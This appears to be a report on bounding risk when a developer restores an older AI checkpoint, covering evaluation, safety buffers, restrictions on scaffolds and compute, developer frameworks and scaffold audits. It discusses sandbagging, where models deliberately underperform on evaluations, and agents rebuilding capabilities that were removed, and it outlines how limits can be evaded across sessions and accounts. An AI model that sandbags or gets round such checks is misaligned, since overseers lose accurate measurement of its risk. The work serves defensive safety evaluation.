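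### When a test result limits the risk

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure of risk, builds similar or easier tasks as a stand-in, gets the model to perform as well as possible on them, and extrapolates from the results to the real risk.

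The third step substitutes a red team, a group of testers acting as attackers, for the people who might misuse the model. The result is an upper bound only if the red team is at least as capable as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform all the likely lone terrorists combined. The contractors would not outperform the whole open-source community, but they can read whatever it publishes, so they can keep up with the terrorists as methods improve.

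The bound holds only while the deployment stays the same. When scaffolding or post-training methods improve, the developer has to rerun the tests. Redwood Research considers this workable as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. Once the weights are public, the developer would have to anticipate everything machine-learning researchers might invent.

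A restored checkpoint may also perform below its ability. It may refuse dangerous tasks, or imitate how a person would approach a problem when another approach would suit it better. It may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research discusses two ways to deal with this:

- **Prompting a "helpful-only" model:** the developer tests a version trained to help with any request. This should remove refusals if the training included some dangerous tasks, but a model that sandbags on only a few important tasks might keep doing so.
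- **Fine-tuning for the task:** the developer trains a copy on tasks like those in the test. If the model underperforms during this training too, the training can correct it.

Neither copy has exactly the restored weights, but either can serve as a cautious substitute for them in the test. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can still give too low a score, because a model's best strategy may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as people did.

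A developer choosing among old checkpoints has the advantage of a series of models to compare. Redwood Research suggests that sandbagging might show up as a departure from the trend across models. If a candidate scores far below both its predecessor and its successor, the developer would therefore need to look more closely before treating the low score as reassuring. The trend is only weak evidence, though, because many capabilities develop unevenly.

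### How large a margin

No test can include techniques that nobody has found yet, so Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin below the dangerous capability level. Developers can build this buffer into the scoring by lowering either the success rate needed to pass a task or the number of tasks a model must pass to count as having the capability. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and the threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks.

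A 10% pass mark already takes repeated attempts into account, because at that success rate a user who can check the answers has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts.

In the example, the third checkpoint scored 38%, which is 12 points below the limit. Some of that margin has to cover measurement error. With 200 tasks, the 95% interval is about 7 points either way, so the true score could be 45%, which leaves 5 points for gains from future techniques. Suppose better scaffolds have raised this checkpoint's score by 7 points in the two years since its release, from 19% to 26%. At that pace, they would use up the remaining 5 points in about a year and a half.

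That estimate could easily be too long. An automatic search can improve a scaffold within hours, and past progress may have been slow only because few people were still working on an old model. Davidson and colleagues write that knowing how fast enhancements improve and whether their combined effect has a ceiling would help in setting a buffer. Neither is known well enough to use. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that evaluation science is not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a developer needs. A buffer should therefore come with a date for the next test.

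Davidson and colleagues add that developers who monitor how people use the model may need less of a buffer and less exhaustive testing. When a risky enhancement appears, a developer that sees the inputs and outputs can restrict features or limit how often someone uses the model. This too works only while people reach the model through the developer's own service.

### Measures beyond the weights

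Going back further makes the model less useful to ordinary users. With the current scaffold and an ordinary budget, the third checkpoint scores 26% and the first scores 45%. If harmless work follows the same pattern, ordinary users would lose 19 points more from going back three releases than from going back one. A developer may therefore restore the more recent checkpoint instead and limit the help it gets. The figures below apply to the first checkpoint, which scores 60% with everything included.

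| Measure | What it could remove in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old scaffold, prompts and skill files | The 15 points from the current scaffold | Users can supply their own scaffold |
| Withdraw tools | Not known without a test | Users and agents can replace many tools |
| Cap the tokens per task | The 7 points from longer attempts | Users can divide a task among sessions |
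| Limit the number of attempts | The 8 points from ten attempts and a verifier | Users can spread attempts among accounts |
| Go back two more releases | 22 points, from 60% to 38% | Ordinary users lose capability too |

The effects of the first four measures may not add up as neatly as they appear to in the table. A model might gain more or less from extra tokens in its old scaffold than in the new one, so the developer would need to test the combination it intends to use.

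**Restoring the scaffold.** A developer controls the scaffold in its own products, but customers who pay for direct access to the model can run it in any scaffold they choose. Restoring old scaffold code could also undo later security fixes, because the permissions, logs and output checks are part of the scaffold. It would be safer to keep the newer controls and remove the parts that add the dangerous capability, such as skill files and memories that the later model wrote. This may not last if the agent can rebuild what the developer removed, as agents did on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

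Withdrawing tools works best when the task depends on a tool that only the developer can provide, such as access to a private database. Users can add back many common tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, because the hosted model only writes the request and the user's own computer carries it out. Removing a tool can also achieve little when the model can do the same work another way, such as by editing files from the command line instead of with file-editing tools.

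**Capping inference compute.** A cap would work best against tasks that need one long run. Every model that successfully attacked AISI's simulated corporate network used at least 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million per session could stop a similar attack run in a single session. But a user could end a session with a summary and start another from it, like the handoff in the poem-writing experiments. The developer would have to recognise that several sessions, perhaps from different accounts, belong to one task. Strict limits would also stop legitimate users from doing long work.

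Repeated attempts are even harder to limit, because one person making ten attempts at the same bug may look much like ten people asking for help with similar bugs. A developer can make some sampling methods less convenient by withholding the model's token probabilities, which power sampling needs, but someone who can test the finished answers doesn't need them.

A rollback also has to close off fine-tuning, because users who can fine-tune the restored model can change the weights that the rollback was meant to fix in place. A scaffold can also change the weights without a person directing each step. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own fine-tuning data and then trains on it. SEAL's performance on earlier tasks declined as updates accumulated, so such a system may not keep improving. Even so, its weights are no longer those of the checkpoint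 the developer tested.

**Securing the later model.** The withdrawn weights still exist after a rollback. An outsider with a copy can run them, and restoring an older checkpoint or capping its tokens does not limit what that outsider can do. Inside the company, the later model could still judge the earlier model's answers or rewrite its scaffold. The developer has to end those uses as well, or include them in the test.

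A developer cannot withdraw techniques already published in papers, open-source scaffolds and shared prompts, and most of them cost little to apply. Davidson and colleagues point out that rules based on large training runs would miss such enhancements, because far more people can afford to develop them than can afford to train a leading model. The developer can withhold its unpublished methods, but it should test the rolled-back model on the assumption that users have everything already published.

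### What current frameworks require

The largest developers have published frameworks that set out when they test models for severe risks. All three frameworks described here account for scaffolding in some way, but their rules for re-testing are poorly suited to a return to an older checkpoint.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, relies mainly on scheduled reports. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. A restored checkpoint in public use would therefore appear in the next report, which could be six months away. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A restored model would seldom require one, because the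 model it replaces was usually more capable.

The main sections of the policy do not list a change of scaffold as a reason for a new analysis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues attribute two other triggers to Anthropic: a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Neither appears in the main sections of the July version, so they may come from an earlier one.

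Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties re-testing more closely to training. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it externally. After a post-training run, it checks whether the new checkpoint is materially more capable than the last one it fully assessed. If so, and if the increase could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable, it repeats the full assessment. Restoring an old checkpoint involves no new post-training run. The restored checkpoint would also appear less capable than the last fully assessed one if that was the withdrawn model.

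The same framework does take later improvements into account. Google DeepMind aims to test with suitable scaffolding and inference compute, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model. It also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model could reach a critical level between assessments. If progress is too fast for this safety buffer, it may test more often or adjust the thresholds. These provisions would let Google DeepMind re-test a restored model in a new scaffold, but leave the decision to the company.

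OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a rule about scaffolds. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, OpenAI evaluates models with the best scaffolds available and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. The framework also covers agentic systems, including major ones used only within the company, if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". A new scaffold around unchanged weights could meet that condition, but a rolled-back model in a new scaffold probably would not unless it surpassed the model OpenAI had withdrawn. When OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

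That newer document explains how OpenAI's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR's (2025) framework document links to the safety chapter of the EU code and has sections on monitoring after release and on updating a model's safety report. A new scaffold could trigger a developer's duty to update without any new training if that duty depends on a change in capability, but the scaffold could go unreported if the duty depends on a new version of the model.

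A developer could avoid these gaps by testing the restored checkpoint and its current scaffold together, as a new system, before the rollback takes effect. The relevant comparison is with the capability limit of concern, because the restored system will usually look safe next to the withdrawn model even if it exceeds that limit.

### Auditing the scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that auditors monitor changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights. Their main concern is an agent that expands its own abilities between assessments. In their example, an agent is held up by a test that fails unpredictably, so it writes a small program to isolate the fault and keeps the program for later rounds. The agent can then check repairs it couldn't check before, though its weights are the same.

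An auditor first needs a list of what the scaffold contains. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open evaluation software, records an agent's tools, the steps of its program and its computing environment as files with version numbers, so an auditor could compare the files from before and after a change. But according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Inspect does not record whether an agent gave itself new abilities during a task. The auditor would therefore also have to examine what the agent wrote and kept.

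The experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues specify, but have not run, would measure how much such changes extend a fixed model's reach. The same model would attempt the same tasks with four scaffolds:

| Scaffold | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| S0 | Write code without any tools |
| S1 | Also run tests |
| S2 | Also search or retrieve code |
| S3 | Also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds |

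Every agent would complete every round, even after solving a task. This would avoid a flaw in the group's earlier measurements, where agents stopped at the first success, so only the harder tasks remained in later rounds. The researchers would record coverage and the improvement in each round. Comparing scaffolds at the same number of attempts would show whether a better scaffold solves new tasks or only solves the same tasks sooner.

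They expect coverage to level off with each of the first three scaffolds, at a higher level if the scaffold extends the model's reach. That level could rise during a run only with S3. If coverage were the same with all four scaffolds, they would not extend the model's reach, and an audit of the weights alone would miss nothing on these tasks. A developer planning a rollback could run the experiment on the checkpoint it intends to restore, and should add a fifth scaffold written by the later model.

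The main practical objection to scaffold audits is that they would raise many false alarms. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their check tends to do this. Extending its reach is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to avoid diminishing returns, so the check can flag agents that will still level off. They also have no clear criterion for when an agent has acquired a new ability. Writing a test for a program is ordinary work, but running it can make new repairs possible, so a strict auditor might have to flag almost every coding session.

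Updating or replacing a working coding scaffold has usually changed scores little, which suggests that most alarms over such changes would be false. A full safety assessment after every update would be expensive and usually find nothing. But a small change occasionally has a large effect. For example, changing two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

A short automated test could distinguish most of these cases. Google DeepMind already describes light versions of its evaluations that it may use to confirm that a changed model remains below its thresholds. A developer could run similar tests on a restored checkpoint whenever its scaffold gains a tool, a stored skill or a larger token budget, and run a full assessment only if the score rises. It should compare each result with the last full assessment, because a series of 2-point gains could use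 up a 10-point margin even if no single update raised concern.
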